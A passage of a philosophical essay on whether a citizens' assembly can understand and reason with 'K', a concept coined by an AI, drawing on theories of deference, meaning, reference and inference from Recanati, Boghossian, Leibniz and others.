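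Reflective beliefs aren't always half-understood. Before 1994, mathematicians understood and firmly believed Fermat's conjecture, that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. The validating context for their belief was at first that the conjecture was very well supported, and later that somebody had proved it. The proof didn't change what they believed, but it allowed them to use the result to prove other theorems.

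The assembly members are in much the same position as Lisa. They intuitively believe that the AI is reliable about plans and that it said Plan A is low in "K". They may also believe that Plan A lacks something a little like fairness. These beliefs support a reflective belief that Plan A is low in K.

### The deferential operator

Sperber explains how a mind can hold such a belief, but says less about what a quoted word like "K" contributes to its content. The philosopher François Recanati explains this with a special kind of concept in *Deferential Concepts* (2000). He gives the example of asking a teacher whether Cicero's prose is full of synecdoches, and what that means. (A synecdoche uses a part to stand for the whole, as in "all hands on deck".) The first question is about Cicero, and it has a correct answer even if the person asking it would not recognise a synecdoche.

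Recanati writes the concept in this question as R_x(s), where s is the borrowed word, x is the person or community it comes from, and R is the deferential operator, which works like mental quotation marks. R_teacher(synecdoche) can be read as "synecdoche, in my teacher's sense".

Recanati explains what such a concept is about by separating character from content. When a doctor says "You have arthritis" and the patient says "I have arthritis", the words "you" and "I" refer to the same woman by different rules. "I" refers to whoever is speaking, and "you" to whoever is being spoken to. The rule is the word's character, and the woman is its content on this occasion. The character of R_doctor(arthritis) is the rule that it takes whatever content the word has for the doctor. Its content is arthritis. So even if the woman has no idea what arthritis is, she believes the same thing about herself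 as the doctor does, but she thinks of the disease in a different way.

According to Recanati, the American philosopher Keith Donnellan thought the woman believes only that she has an ailment the doctor calls arthritis. On this view, when she tells her husband "I have arthritis", her sentence means that she has arthritis, but her belief is partly about the word "arthritis".

If doctors had always used the word "arthritis" for migraine, and the woman's joints were just as they are, the belief Donnellan attributes to her would have been false, because she would not have had an ailment that doctors called arthritis. The belief Recanati attributes to her would still have been true, because she would have had the same disease under another name. Recanati similarly argues that a concept that just meant "tree called an elm" would not be a concept of elms, since people could have called beeches "elms".

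Recanati's view also fits better with what the woman wants. If she hopes to be rid of her arthritis, the doctors renaming it would not satisfy that hope. Donnellan could reply that she wants to be rid of the ailment and uses the name only to pick it out. But then she has a thought about the ailment, which is close to Recanati's view.

He also quotes David Kaplan on the power that language adds to thought. Kaplan's colour-blind dog cannot think that Kaplan is wearing a red shirt. Kaplan's colour-blind colleague can, and can even think that Aristotle wore a red shirt, because the colleague has the word "red". If Kaplan is right, a member of the assembly can have thoughts about K without being able to detect it.

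The disagreement would affect the assembly's rule that no future plan may be low in K. On Donnellan's view, those who vote for the rule have in mind whatever the AI calls K. If a later version of the AI used "K" to mean cheapness, their rule would forbid expensive plans. On Recanati's view, they have the quality itself in mind, so the later version would be misapplying their rule. But the members could hardly detect the mistake, because they rely entirely on the AI to tell them what K is in complicated cases.

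### Is partial understanding a kind of quotation?

Andrew Woodfield accepts that people sometimes think in quotation marks. In his example, someone who knows no Czech points at a menu and says, "For lunch I shall have 'kachna'", without knowing that it means duck. But he thinks Recanati was wrong to extend this to ordinary partial understanding. Burge's patient knows a lot about arthritis and is not consciously quoting anyone.

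Woodfield also objects that understanding improves gradually, whereas a word either has quotation marks or does not. If a learner starts with R_teacher(synecdoche) and ends with the ordinary concept of a synecdoche, one must replace the other at a particular moment.

Recanati accepts both points and changes the theory. He rejects the idea that the mind leaves a half-understood word unmarked and interprets it deferentially by default, because he holds that a thought can only be made of parts that already have some meaning, which an uninterpreted word lacks. He proposes instead that a public word is itself a concept from the moment someone learns it, with a deferential meaning at first. As people learn more, they connect this concept with others they have formed themselves. Recanati compares this to recognising something seen before, when "that object I saw the other day" and "that object in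 front of me" merge into one. He is sure that such a merger can be gradual but admits that he does not know how to describe it, so the revised theory allows for partial understanding without explaining it.

Villanueva Fernández (2006), in *Ascriptions with an Attitude*, distinguishes two kinds of deference. In deliberate deference, a speaker shifts to someone else's way of using a word and intends the audience to notice the shift. In default deference there is no shift, and the word has whatever meaning the rules of the shared language give it. People usually use "arthritis" with default deference. The members of the assembly would at first use "K" with deliberate deference, but after a month they might use it with each other without thinking of the AI. They would then be less aware of their dependence on the AI but just as dependent, because only the AI could settle how to use "K" in a hard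 case, whereas many doctors know the English rules for "arthritis".

The table applies the four accounts to the assembly.

| Account | What a member believes about Plan A |
|---|---|
| Sperber | That it is low in K, a reflective belief for which "the AI is reliable and says so" vouches |
| Donnellan | That it is low in the quality that the AI calls K |
| Recanati | That it is low in K, where the member's concept is R_AI(K) |
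| Woodfield | On first hearing the word, much as Recanati says; later, that it is low in K, a quality the member partly understands |

Woodfield's distinction seems right for the assembly. Quotation is a good description of someone who heard of K on the news this morning, but it fits less well for a member who has spent a month on examples and can classify the simple plans unaided. However, all four accounts depend on the AI meaning something by "K".

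### Where the chain of deference ends

Recanati's Groundedness Thesis is that a deferential use of a word is grounded only if the chain of deference ends with someone who uses the word without deferring. The patient can borrow "arthritis" from a neighbour who borrowed it from a nurse, as long as the chain leads to someone who knows what arthritis is. If every English speaker meant by "elm" whatever other people meant by it, the word would not refer to any tree.

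Woodfield rejects the thesis. He points to cases where people defer to others who also defer, with no clear stopping point. A modest expert may defer to a greater expert, and a rational person will always defer if there is good reason to.

Recanati replies that Woodfield's cases involve a different sort of deference, which he explains with a distinction borrowed from Donnellan. Everyone can tell water from gin and olive oil. But Putnam's imaginary planet Twin Earth has lakes of a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, and people would need a chemist to tell them that it wasn't water. Chemists could defer to better chemists about this for ever, and the word "water" would still have an extension, because ordinary people can point to samples in lakes and rivers, and the hidden nature of those samples determines what else counts as water. Someone who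 cannot recognise an elm has no such samples, and Recanati thinks that only cases like this require the chain of deference to end with somebody who can recognise the thing in question.

K falls somewhere in between. The members can recognise simple cases, so they have some samples. If those samples shared a single hidden nature, as samples of water do, K might have an extension even if neither people nor the AI understood it. But a handful of plans that are low in K will have many other things in common, and there is no science of plans, comparable to chemistry, that could identify which of them matters. The samples therefore don't settle the harder cases, and the members defer to the AI on those.

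If the AI used the word "elm", the chain would run through the AI to the botanists whose writing it learned from. But it coined "K" itself, so the chain ends with the AI.

### Does the AI itself understand K?

If the AI has the concept of K, it can end the chain just as a botanist can, but researchers disagree about whether language models understand anything. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

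One argument in favour comes from Piantadosi and Hill, who hold that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts. People do not perceive justice, prime numbers or quarks directly either, and a system can learn from text how such concepts are related. On this view, the AI has the concept of K if it connects K in the right ways to its other concepts.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, use the word "and" to object to Piantadosi and Hill's kind of theory. According to that kind of theory, to mean "and" by a word is to follow two rules: from A and B separately, infer "A and B", and from "A and B", infer either one. But an electrical circuit can have the same structure, with high and low voltage in place of true and false, and nobody thinks the circuit means anything. A pattern of relations therefore has no particular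 meaning until something connects it to the world. The objection is convincing for a pattern as small as the rules for "and". It may be weaker for a network of many thousands of relations, since few other things would have the same structure, but it still applies.

The case closest to K is the novel reference problem, which Lederman and Mahowald (2024) describe in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*. Language models seem able to invent a name for something they have just created and use it to refer to that thing. For instance, a model might design a garden and give its fountain a name that nobody has used before. The name cannot have got its reference from the training text. Lederman and Mahowald think the simplest explanation is that the model has beliefs, desires and intentions of a limited kind. They connect this with interpretationism, the view that a system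 has such states if and only if they explain its behaviour well. Anyone who takes interpretationism seriously should therefore count invented names as some evidence that language models have these states.

The same reasoning applies to an AI that coins "K", uses it consistently and corrects people who misapply it. But if behaviour is the test, the AI's explanations count as well as its classifications. Gemma applied one of its new words almost perfectly but explained it as "solitary", so its behaviour only partly fitted the hypothesis that it understood the word. The computer scientist Ellie Pavlick thinks that thought experiments alone cannot settle such questions and that researchers should examine what happens inside the models.

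Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that language models can have the intentions that meaning requires. They imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying animal and says that a bat is stuck there. Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Most people would judge her statement false, even though it would be true if "bat" meant a cricket bat, so what she meant by "bat" depends on her own intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a language model has no comparable intention, because it represents the letters of "bat" by the same list of numbers for both kinds of bat, and its training teaches it only to predict text.

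Their claim about the numbers is true only of the list the model starts with. Later layers compute new lists that also depend on the surrounding words, and these usually differ between the animal and the cricket bat. It is harder to say whether this difference amounts to an intention. A system trained to predict text may have to keep track of what writers mean to do this well, but that is different from having intentions of its own.

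### Do its words borrow their content from people?

A more modest view is that the AI understands nothing, but its words still have the meanings people have given them. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, ask the reader to imagine ants that happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand. The ants have said nothing, but a logic student named Luke who texts the same sentence has said something false, since it was Kurt Gödel who proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke's only belief about Giuseppe Peano is wrong, and he could not tell Peano from Gödel, but his word "Peano" still refers to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen explain this by the word's history, which leads back through generations of speakers to Peano.

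A language model trained on the sentence Luke read might produce that sentence too. Its training text has the same history as the text Luke read, so the model's lack of contact with the world does not show that its words fail to refer. Mandelkern and Linzen support this by imagining Izzy, who has been in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and communicates only through text on a screen. If Izzy learned to use the screen well, most people would accept that his word "Peano" referred to Peano.

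They do not claim to have shown that a model's words refer. They think that depends on whether the model belongs to our linguistic community, and perhaps on whether it has some slight, unspoken intention to use words as that community does. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think this intention is essential, and quote the philosopher Saul Kripke in support. To borrow a word's reference, a person has to intend to use the word as the people they learned it from do. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not using it to refer to the emperor.

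Even if models can borrow words this way, the argument does not cover "K", which has no history before the AI coined it. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) reports that Koch also argues that models inherit reference from their training data, for proper names and certain basic terms. To show how far borrowing can extend, Lederman and Mahowald imagine a program that takes a sentence about Shakespeare and swaps in another name, producing "Barack Obama was born in 1564". Perhaps nobody has ever had this thought, but the sentence is meaningful because the program borrowed both the name and the structure from people. Such a program can make new sentences from existing words, but it can't give meaning to a new word in the same way.

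If this is the only way an AI's words can have content, "K" would be an empty word in the otherwise meaningful sentence "Plan A is low in K." On Recanati's account, R_AI(K) would then have a character but no content, because its rule directs the member to a content that "K" does not have for the AI. The assembly's members would have no complete belief about Plan A, not even a false one, and they would not notice anything wrong.

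In other cases a reader can supply the missing meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that everything a language model writes is strictly meaningless, but that readers treat it as if a competent speaker had written it. They call the result ersatz meaning. Someone who asks whether any mammals can fly and gets an answer about bats will naturally think of the animal, and may learn something true. But this works only if readers already have the concept, and the members cannot supply a meaning for "K" because they lack the concept.

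They could, however, name the quality themselves. Kripke allowed that people can introduce a name with a description as well as by pointing. The assembly could declare that "K" stands for the quality that guides this AI's classifications of plans. The chain of deference would then end with people naming the quality, and the AI would only need to detect it, as litmus paper detects acids, without having to understand it.

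If the word then spread to newspapers and council meetings, people would build up a history of using it. *Technohybridism* points out that philosophers have concentrated on whether models acquire meaning from a community and have paid less attention to how model outputs in turn change the community's own use of words. Under the Groundedness Thesis, "K" would not gain a content just by becoming popular if everybody still meant by it whatever the AI meant. The assembly's declaration might give it one, but only if a single quality guides the AI's classifications.

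### Can use alone fix what "K" means?

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever argue that an AI's output can stand for a definite quality whether or not the AI understands it. They think the output gets its content from the system's history and its place in the world, just as a banknote gets its value from how people use it. They therefore think it is a mistake to look for that content in the network's calculations, just as examining a banknote's threads wouldn't show why it is valuable.

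Cappelen and Dever's main example is an imaginary program, SmartCredit, that classifies loan applicants as high or low risk. Programmers collect past cases, label each one "high risk" or "low risk", and adjust the program until its answers match the labels. Cappelen and Dever propose that this training ties the output to the property of being high risk. The training replaces the event in which people first give something a name, and the program doesn't need to have any intentions.

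Cappelen and Deutsch go further in *Reference Without Deference*, arguing that sharing a content with other people does not depend on deferring to them either. If they are right, the members can share a content with the AI without R_AI(K) or any other kind of deference. The Groundedness Thesis might still be true of people who defer, but it would no longer explain how the members' word gets its content.

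Even for SmartCredit, it is hard to say exactly which property the program detects. Suppose a programmer wrongly labels three people as high risk among thousands of correct cases. The program may have learned to detect high risk, or it may have learned to detect the property of being either high risk or one of those three people. The answer can also depend on how the programmers score the program's mistakes. Suppose SmartCredit gives an applicant who really is high risk a 1% chance of being so, and then lowers this to 0.1%. The penalty rises by less than 2% under the Brier score, a common scoring method, but by 50% under log-loss, another common method. Two programs trained on the same cases using different scoring methods might therefore treat an unusual group, such as bitcoin speculators, quite differently, and one could argue that they detect different properties.

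Cappelen and Dever would settle such questions by choosing the theory of content that gives the most knowledge to the people who interpret the system. An output's meaning could then depend partly on who uses it and for what. For example, it could depend on whether a bank has many customers who speculate in bitcoin.

Nobody labelled a set of plans as high or low in K, so the assembly cannot explain the word's content in this way. Cappelen and Dever do discuss a program more like the assembly's AI. A bank lets it approve loans by any criteria and trains it only on how well the bank is doing. The bank's profits rise sharply, but the programmers no longer know what the program is selecting for. Cappelen and Dever admit that it may be especially hard to say what such programs are about. Their theory is therefore least helpful for systems that find their own categories, which are the ones most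 likely to have AI-only concepts.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object, more basically, that effects do not generally represent their causes. They apply this objection to Cappelen and Dever's suggestion that a name in an AI system can refer to the main causal source of the information the system associates with it. Millions of people are named Muhammad, but a famous boxer might be the main source of the information a model associates with the name. If a bank's chatbot told another Muhammad his credit score, the name would refer to the boxer under this rule. This seems a good objection to that rule, but another externalist theory could give weight to the conversation in which the name occurs.

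Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community whose language has the same sentences as English but very different meanings. A model trained on its texts would end up with exactly the same weights as one trained on English, so they conclude that the meanings made no difference to the model. But Burge's patient is also internally identical in two communities where "arthritis" means different things. If his words can still differ in meaning, it is not clear why a model's words could not. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would presumably answer that the patient intends to speak his community's language. The dispute then depends on whether words need such an intention to have the community's meanings, and neither side has an argument that the other should find compelling.

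The assembly can use the word without settling this dispute. If the AI's classifications follow one quality, the members can name it and have beliefs about it, whatever is or isn't going on in the AI's mind. They can partly check whether the classifications follow one quality by giving the AI the same plan several times in different words. Inconsistent answers would be evidence against it, but consistent answers would not prove much, because a system can also apply an arbitrary mixture of criteria consistently.

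The members could also ask a second AI that had learned from the same data. Cappelen and Dever note that two such systems can classify new cases slightly differently if their training involves some randomness, and they conclude that the systems are detecting different properties. If the two AIs disagreed about a complicated plan, the members could not tell whether one AI was wrong about K or the members had been using "K" for two different qualities.

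## How can reasoning with an ungrasped concept go wrong?

Even if the AI's classifications do follow a single quality, the members can still make mistakes in what they infer from their belief that Plan A is low in it. What the AI tells them about K may contain a contradiction, the word may commit them to a claim that nobody has discussed, or its meaning may change between steps of an argument. People make these mistakes with ordinary concepts too, but someone who grasps a concept is more likely to notice them.

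### Thinking with signs

People often think with words in place of the ideas behind them. In *Meditations on Knowledge, Truth and Ideas* (1684), the German philosopher G. W. Leibniz gave the example of a chiliagon, a polygon with a thousand equal sides. Someone who thinks about a chiliagon doesn't usually consider what a side or equality is. They use the words and remember that they know what the words mean. Leibniz called this blind or symbolic thinking, and found it in algebra, in arithmetic and almost everywhere else. It is hard to avoid, because nobody can keep all the parts of a very complicated notion in mind at once.

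Leibniz graded knowledge partly by how much of it a person could spell out. A painter may reliably tell good work from bad without being able to say what the bad work lacks. An assayer can do better by listing the marks that distinguish gold from all similar metals, such as its weight, its colour and the acid that dissolves it. But he may not be able to say how he recognises yellow. Leibniz wasn't sure that people could spell out any notion completely, though he thought they came close with numbers.

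With complicated plans, the members can't even do what the painter does. Their blind thinking also differs from a geometer's, because the geometer can stop at any point and explain what a chiliagon is, while the members can only ask the AI for more words.

Leibniz warned that a complicated notion can contain a contradiction that nobody sees. (Sperber had a similar worry when he suggested that minds keep half-understood ideas apart from the rest.) Leibniz's favourite example was the fastest motion. Suppose a wheel turns with the fastest motion possible and has a nail in its rim. If one spoke extended beyond the rim, its tip would move faster than the nail, because it would travel round a larger circle in the same time. The nail's motion would therefore not be the fastest. Leibniz concluded that nothing could fit the phrase "the fastest motion", even though everyone understands it.

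He used this point against an old argument for the existence of God, which Descartes had revived. According to this argument, God is by definition the most perfect being and existence is a perfection, so God exists. Leibniz believed the conclusion but thought the argument proved only that, if a most perfect being is possible, God exists. He thought people need to know that something could fit a definition before they draw conclusions from it. In his view, they can find this out by analysing the notion into parts that they know to be possible and compatible, or by learning from experience that the thing exists, since whatever exists is possible.

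Experience may not show the members, who can't analyse K, that their reasoning with it can fail. Experience seems to help them because the AI really does classify plans, but those classifications may not rank the plans from highest to lowest. Suppose the AI calls one plan higher in K than another if it does better on at least two of three measures. The measures rank three plans, from best to worst, as P, Q, R; Q, R, P; and R, P, Q. Then P is higher in K than Q, Q is higher than R, and R is higher than P. The AI could report each of these comparisons consistently for years. But if a member proposed that the assembly adopt whichever of the three was highest in K, no plan would fit the description, because each has another above it.

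Leibniz's example also shows how easily someone can find a contradiction that isn't there. Physicists now hold that nothing moves faster than light in empty space, so light has the fastest motion. No nail can reach that speed, however long the spoke. Leibniz's contradiction came as much from his assumption that a longer spoke could beat any speed as from the notion of a fastest motion. Similarly, a member who thinks the AI has contradicted itself about K may only be relying on a mistaken assumption of their own.

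### Words that bring conclusions with them

A concept can be consistent and still lead people to conclusions they have no reason to accept. Logicians often describe a word by two kinds of rule. An introduction rule states what entitles someone to assert a sentence containing the word, and an elimination rule states what they may infer from that sentence. For example, an introduction rule for "or" lets anyone who knows that it is raining infer that it is raining or snowing.

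In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior invented the word "tonk" to show that people can't choose such rules as they like. From any sentence A, one may infer "A tonk B", and from "A tonk B", one may infer B. The first rule is borrowed from "or" and the second from "and". With these rules, the assembly could settle its business quickly:

1. Snow is white.
2. So snow is white tonk the assembly should choose Plan B.
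3. So the assembly should choose Plan B.

The same two steps would prove that it should choose Plan A, or anything else. Most philosophers think tonk refutes the view that any set of rules can give a word a meaning and is then automatically valid, but *Talking with Tonkers* argues that it does not.

Nuel Belnap proposed a test that tonk fails. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sentence Connectives in Formal Logic*, he held that a logical word with given rules exists only if adding those rules to the logic people already have gives a conservative extension, one that proves nothing new in the old vocabulary. Romero Rodríguez points out that tonk makes everything provable only if people can chain inferences, so that whatever follows from a consequence of A also follows from A. Belnap noted in 1962 that tonk's rules could be compatible with other kinds of logic. But an assembly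 could hardly adopt a logic without chaining, because nearly every argument it hears is a chain of steps.

The English philosopher Michael Dummett found a fault similar to that of "tonk" in a word people really used, "Boche", an old term of abuse for Germans. Paul Boghossian gives the word's rules in *Blind Reasoning* (Boghossian and Williamson, 2003), a debate with Timothy Williamson. From "x is German", one may infer "x is Boche", and from "x is Boche", one may infer "x is cruel". Anyone who follows both rules is committed to the claim that all Germans are cruel. That claim does not contain the word "Boche", and a person could use the word for years without ever stating the claim.

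"K" could work in the same way. Suppose the AI calls a plan low in K whenever there are fewer than two ways to reverse it. The members have been impressed by its examples and have accepted that they should reject any plan low in K. They then consider a new plan, Plan C:

1. There are fewer than two ways to reverse Plan C.
2. So Plan C is low in K.
3. So the assembly should reject Plan C.

This argument would work for any other plan of the kind, so the members are committed to rejecting every plan with fewer than two ways to reverse it. This rule does not mention K, and nobody has discussed it. Some members would probably object if another member proposed it openly. It would forbid the assembly to seal radioactive waste too deep for anyone ever to dig up, which some people favour because nobody could undo it. It would also forbid a plan that a single vote could cancel, because a vote is only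 one way to reverse it, however easy.

Both rules are needed for this result. If the members knew only when the AI applies "low in K", the term would be a convenient label for some of the plans that are hard to reverse, and the members would have no reason to reject those plans. If they had only agreed to reject plans low in K, they would not yet know which plans to reject. In practice, they may never learn the AI's rule about reversing plans. They would then not have knowingly accepted anything about such plans, but their votes would still follow the rule as long as they trusted the AI's classifications.

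Banning every new word that fails Belnap's test would be a mistake, though, because a concept that never led to a new conclusion about anything else would hardly be worth borrowing from an AI. When doctors acquired the concept of a germ, they could infer from an infected wound that it contained bacteria, and from this that surgeons should boil their instruments. That advice does not mention germs, and most surgeons had not accepted it before. Conitzer's ants, which had no concept of infectious disease, needed new conclusions of this kind.

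The American philosopher Robert Brandom, whom Boghossian quotes, thinks people should ask whether they ought to endorse the inference a concept contains, not whether the inference is new. On this view, "Boche" is objectionable because the step from being German to being cruel is indefensible. The rule about reversing plans may be sensible, since a fifty-year plan might well need a second way out in case the first fails. Belnap's test can't show whether the rule is sensible, but it does produce a claim in familiar words that the assembly's members can debate.

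### Blind but blameless inferences

Even if the conclusion is true, the members may not be justified in drawing it. Boghossian's main question in *Blind Reasoning* is when an inference passes justification from its premises to its conclusion. Validity isn't enough for this. For example, someone might read that x, y and z are positive whole numbers and that n is a whole number greater than 2, and infer straight away that xⁿ + yⁿ is not equal to zⁿ. Because Fermat's last theorem is true, this inference never leads from a truth to a falsehood, but a person who makes it on no other basis is only lucky to be right.

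Reliability isn't enough to justify a belief either. Boghossian borrows an example from Laurence BonJour about Norman, a reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that he or anyone else has such a power. Norman suddenly comes to believe that the President is in New York, and he is right. Most people would say he isn't justified in believing it. Members who accepted the AI's verdicts about K without any evidence of its reliability would be in Norman's position, even if the AI never made a mistake.

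These cases suggest that people must be able to work out, by reflection alone, that their premises support their conclusion. Boghossian argues that this demands too much. Suppose someone believes that if today is the 20th, a pianist is playing tonight. They also believe that today is the 20th, so they infer that she is playing. To show first that this inference is valid, they would have to reason that all inferences of this form are valid, that this is one, and that it is therefore valid. But this reasoning has the same form as the inference they were trying to justify.

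Some inferences must therefore be blind but blameless, in Boghossian's terms. He first suggests that people may make an inference without further support if they could not have one of its concepts without being willing to make it. Someone who would never infer that the pianist was playing tonight could hardly have the concept "if" at all, so no one who has the concept could have looked for a justification before being willing to make the inference.

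As it stands, this suggestion would also excuse people who use "Boche". Boghossian's invented word "flurg" shows that the problem remains even when the conclusion is true. From "x is an elliptic equation", one may infer "x is flurg", and from "x is flurg", one may infer that x corresponds to a modular form, a highly symmetrical kind of function. Together, the rules imply that every elliptic equation corresponds to a modular form. Mathematicians have since proved this conjecture, but Andrew Wiles had to prove a large part of it to reach Fermat's last theorem, and inventing a word with these rules could not have replaced his proof.

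Boghossian thinks concepts like "flurg" are faulty because people can't have them without taking for granted that something fits them. Physicists avoid this mistake with "neutrino", he thinks, because they can use the word without accepting the theory of neutrinos. They only have to accept that if anything fits the theory, neutrinos do. A sceptic can therefore understand the word and still deny that there are neutrinos. Boghossian recommends such conditional concepts whenever they are available. They aren't available for "if" and other basic logical words, because people need those words to state the condition, which is why inferring with "if" is blameless.

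A word can pass Belnap's test and still be defective in Boghossian's sense. In another of his examples, a theorist believes that water is made of some other stuff, which is itself made of H₂O, and calls this stuff "aqua". The rules for "aqua" allow one to infer that water is aqua and that aqua is H₂O. Someone who already knows that water is H₂O learns nothing new about water from these rules, but they can't have the concept without being willing to believe in a substance that doesn't exist.

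The assembly could follow Boghossian's recommendation and adopt a conditional version of K. The members might agree that if plans with fewer than two ways to reverse them always score low on some quality, and if a low score on it is a good reason to reject a plan, then K is that quality. They could accept this without rejecting any plans, then ask whether a single quality meets both conditions. But they would have to write the conditions down, and for an AI-only concept they could write down only those that the AI had managed to describe.

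Williamson rejects Boghossian's assumption that a concept comes with compulsory inferences. He argues that someone can refuse a supposedly compulsory inference and still have the concept, because they understand a word for it. This seems right for K, because a member could learn to classify simple plans without agreeing to reject any of them. "Reject any plan low in K" would then be an ordinary premise, and a member who found its consequences unacceptable could give it up and still use the word.

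### When the word changes between two steps

All this assumes that "K" means the same thing throughout an argument. In 1992 Boghossian used a story about a man called Peter to argue that a word's meaning could change without the person who used it being able to tell. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Problem with Critical Reasoning*, Peter is a fan of the opera singer Luciano Pavarotti. Somebody secretly moves him to Twin Earth, where he buys albums by an identical singer, Twin Pavarotti. Nothing seems different to Peter, but after long enough there, his new beliefs about "Pavarotti" are about Twin Pavarotti. He then remembers something he saw back on Earth and reasons as follows:

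1. Pavarotti has swum in Lake Taupo.
2. Yesterday I heard Pavarotti sing.
3. So yesterday I heard someone sing who has swum in that lake.

The first premise is about the singer on Earth and the second is about his double, so the conclusion does not follow. However carefully Peter thinks about his argument, he won't find anything wrong with it.

This is a problem for anyone who agrees with Putnam and Burge that the content of people's thoughts depends on their surroundings. Boghossian (2010) explains in *The transparency of mental content revisited* that we normally distinguish errors of fact from errors of reasoning. A perfectly rational person can lack information, and Peter seems to lack only the information that he has moved. But if Putnam and Burge are right, he has made a simple logical mistake.

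Such mistakes can happen without secret journeys to other planets. Boghossian observes in *Further thoughts on the transparency of mental content* that if people's concepts depend on the experts around them, they will pick up conflicting concepts all the time as they drift between communities that use words differently. When a company updates an AI, the expert changes while everyone else stays where they are. Suppose the members spend March learning about K, and the AI's examples convince them to reject any plan low in K. In May the company replaces the AI with a new version under the same name. In June the new version reports that Plan A is low in K, and the members reject the plan.

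If the two versions sort plans by slightly different qualities, this argument has the same fault as Peter's. The members' reasons for their rule concern a different quality from the one in the report about Plan A. A proof-checking program would not catch this, because it treats every "K" as the same symbol.

Some philosophers deny that Peter equivocates. Michael Tye argues that the new concept completely displaces the old one, even in Peter's memories. On this view, Peter's argument is valid, but its first premise is a false memory about Twin Pavarotti. If "K" behaved this way, the rule from March would become a rule about the new version's quality. The members' argument would be valid too, but the examples they saw in March might be no evidence for the rule they were now following.

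Burge instead thinks memory keeps one concept fixed throughout a piece of reasoning. One objection is that the concept would then depend on which premise Peter happened to think of first. For the assembly, it would depend on whether the secretary read out the rule before or after the report on Plan A.

Robert Stalnaker attributes the error to a hidden premise. In his example, John looks at a harbour and mistakes the bow of one ship and the stern of another for parts of the same ship. He reasons that this ship is an aircraft carrier, that this ship is British, and that there is therefore a British aircraft carrier in the harbour. Stalnaker thinks John's reasoning is fine but rests on a tacit, false assumption that the two ships are one. Boghossian replies that this explanation works for John, who would understand if told that there were two ships, but not for Peter, who has a single word,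 "water", for two different liquids. If someone told Peter that the stuff in front of him was water in one sense but not in the other, he would hear "this is water and not water", which sounds like a contradiction.

The members of the assembly are more like John. They know they rely on a program and that companies update programs, so they can use two words, "K-March" and "K-June". Their argument then needs the further premise that any plan low in K-June is also low in K-March. A member who sees this premise written down can ask what evidence supports it. Boghossian's reply to Stalnaker therefore has much less force here than in Peter's case.

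Mark Sainsbury and Tye defend Peter differently. They argue that he is rational even though his argument is invalid, because it is reasonable for him to assume that the name has a single meaning. Roy Sorensen and Paulo Faria think instead that Peter is irrational through bad luck. In June, the members could appeal to Sainsbury and Tye's excuse if nobody had told them about the update, but not if they had ignored a notice they received in May.

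People can also have two words for one concept without realising it. Boghossian describes Paul, who has never seen a cat but learns the word "chat" from his French nanny. Paul accepts that all chats have tails. Later he meets his English cousins' Manx cat, which has no tail, and accepts that not all cats have tails. If Burge is right about concepts, Paul now has two contradictory beliefs, and he can't discover this by reflection. Planners might similarly already have a word for K, such as "resilience". A member could then vote to protect K in the morning and against protecting resilience in the afternoon.

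How much a change of version matters depends on how often the versions disagree. Suppose the old and new versions agree on 95 per cent of cases, and the assembly uses the new one to classify ten independent plans. The chance that the old version would have classified all ten the same way is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, so there is about a 40 per cent chance that it would have classified at least one differently.

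A figure of 95 per cent can also conceal larger differences. If the old version called 5 per cent of plans low in K and the new one called none low, the two would agree on 95 per cent of plans, but the new version would never object to anything. Or suppose the versions agree on all of 900 simple plans but on only half of 100 complicated ones, which are the plans for which the members rely on the AI. The versions still agree on 95 per cent overall, but the chance that they agree on all of ten complicated plans is about one in a thousand.

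### What the members could check for themselves

The members can look for such changes without grasping K. They could record how the old version classified a fixed set of plans, then give the same plans to the new version. If the versions disagreed on 5 per cent of plans like these, a test with ten plans would probably miss the change, but a test with 59 would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one disagreement. The set should contain plenty of complicated plans. The members would also need to have asked the old version about each plan more than once, because the same version can give different answers to the same question. Even then, as with two AIs that disagree, they could not tell whether the new version was using a different quality or had corrected the old version's mistakes.

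Checking for contradictions in the AI's comparisons is easier. The members could ask the AI to compare ten plans two at a time, which would take 45 questions, and then look for any three that it ranks in a circle, with A above B, B above C, and C above A. They could do this without understanding K. A circle would show that "the plan highest in K" may not describe any plan. Even without a circle, the AI might have told them something about K that could not be true of any quality.

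To find out what "K" commits them to, they could collect the plans that the AI has called low in K and look for a shared feature that they can describe in ordinary words. If they suspected that reversibility mattered, they could test this with two invented plans that differed only in whether there were one or two ways to reverse them. This method would probably find a rule as short as the one in the example. It would be much less likely to find a rule that combined hundreds of conditions, and an AI-only concept may well have a rule like that.

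They can still ask whether they would have rejected each plan without hearing about K. If they would have, they can rely on their own reasons. If they can't find anything wrong with the plan, K may have revealed a fault they had missed or led them to reject a good plan, and they can't find out which by looking at the plan again.

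## What makes a conclusion one's own?

Even if K has revealed a real fault in Plan A, and the members' argument against the plan contains no mistake, someone could still object that the conclusion is the AI's and not theirs. The English philosopher John Locke made a similar complaint in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), where he wrote that "the floating of other mens Opinions in our brains" does not add to our knowledge, even if the opinions are true. He compared such opinions to fairy money, which is gold in the giver's hand but turns to leaves and dust when the receiver tries to use it.

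Immanuel Kant, in *What Is Enlightenment?* (1784), urged people to have the courage to use their own understanding. He called people immature if they could not do so without another person's guidance, and one of his examples was someone who relies on a book to think for them. But he blamed them for this only if they lacked courage or resolve, not if they lacked understanding. By Kant's standard, a member who could learn K but can't be bothered is at fault, while one who has tried for a year and failed still needs guidance but is not to blame.

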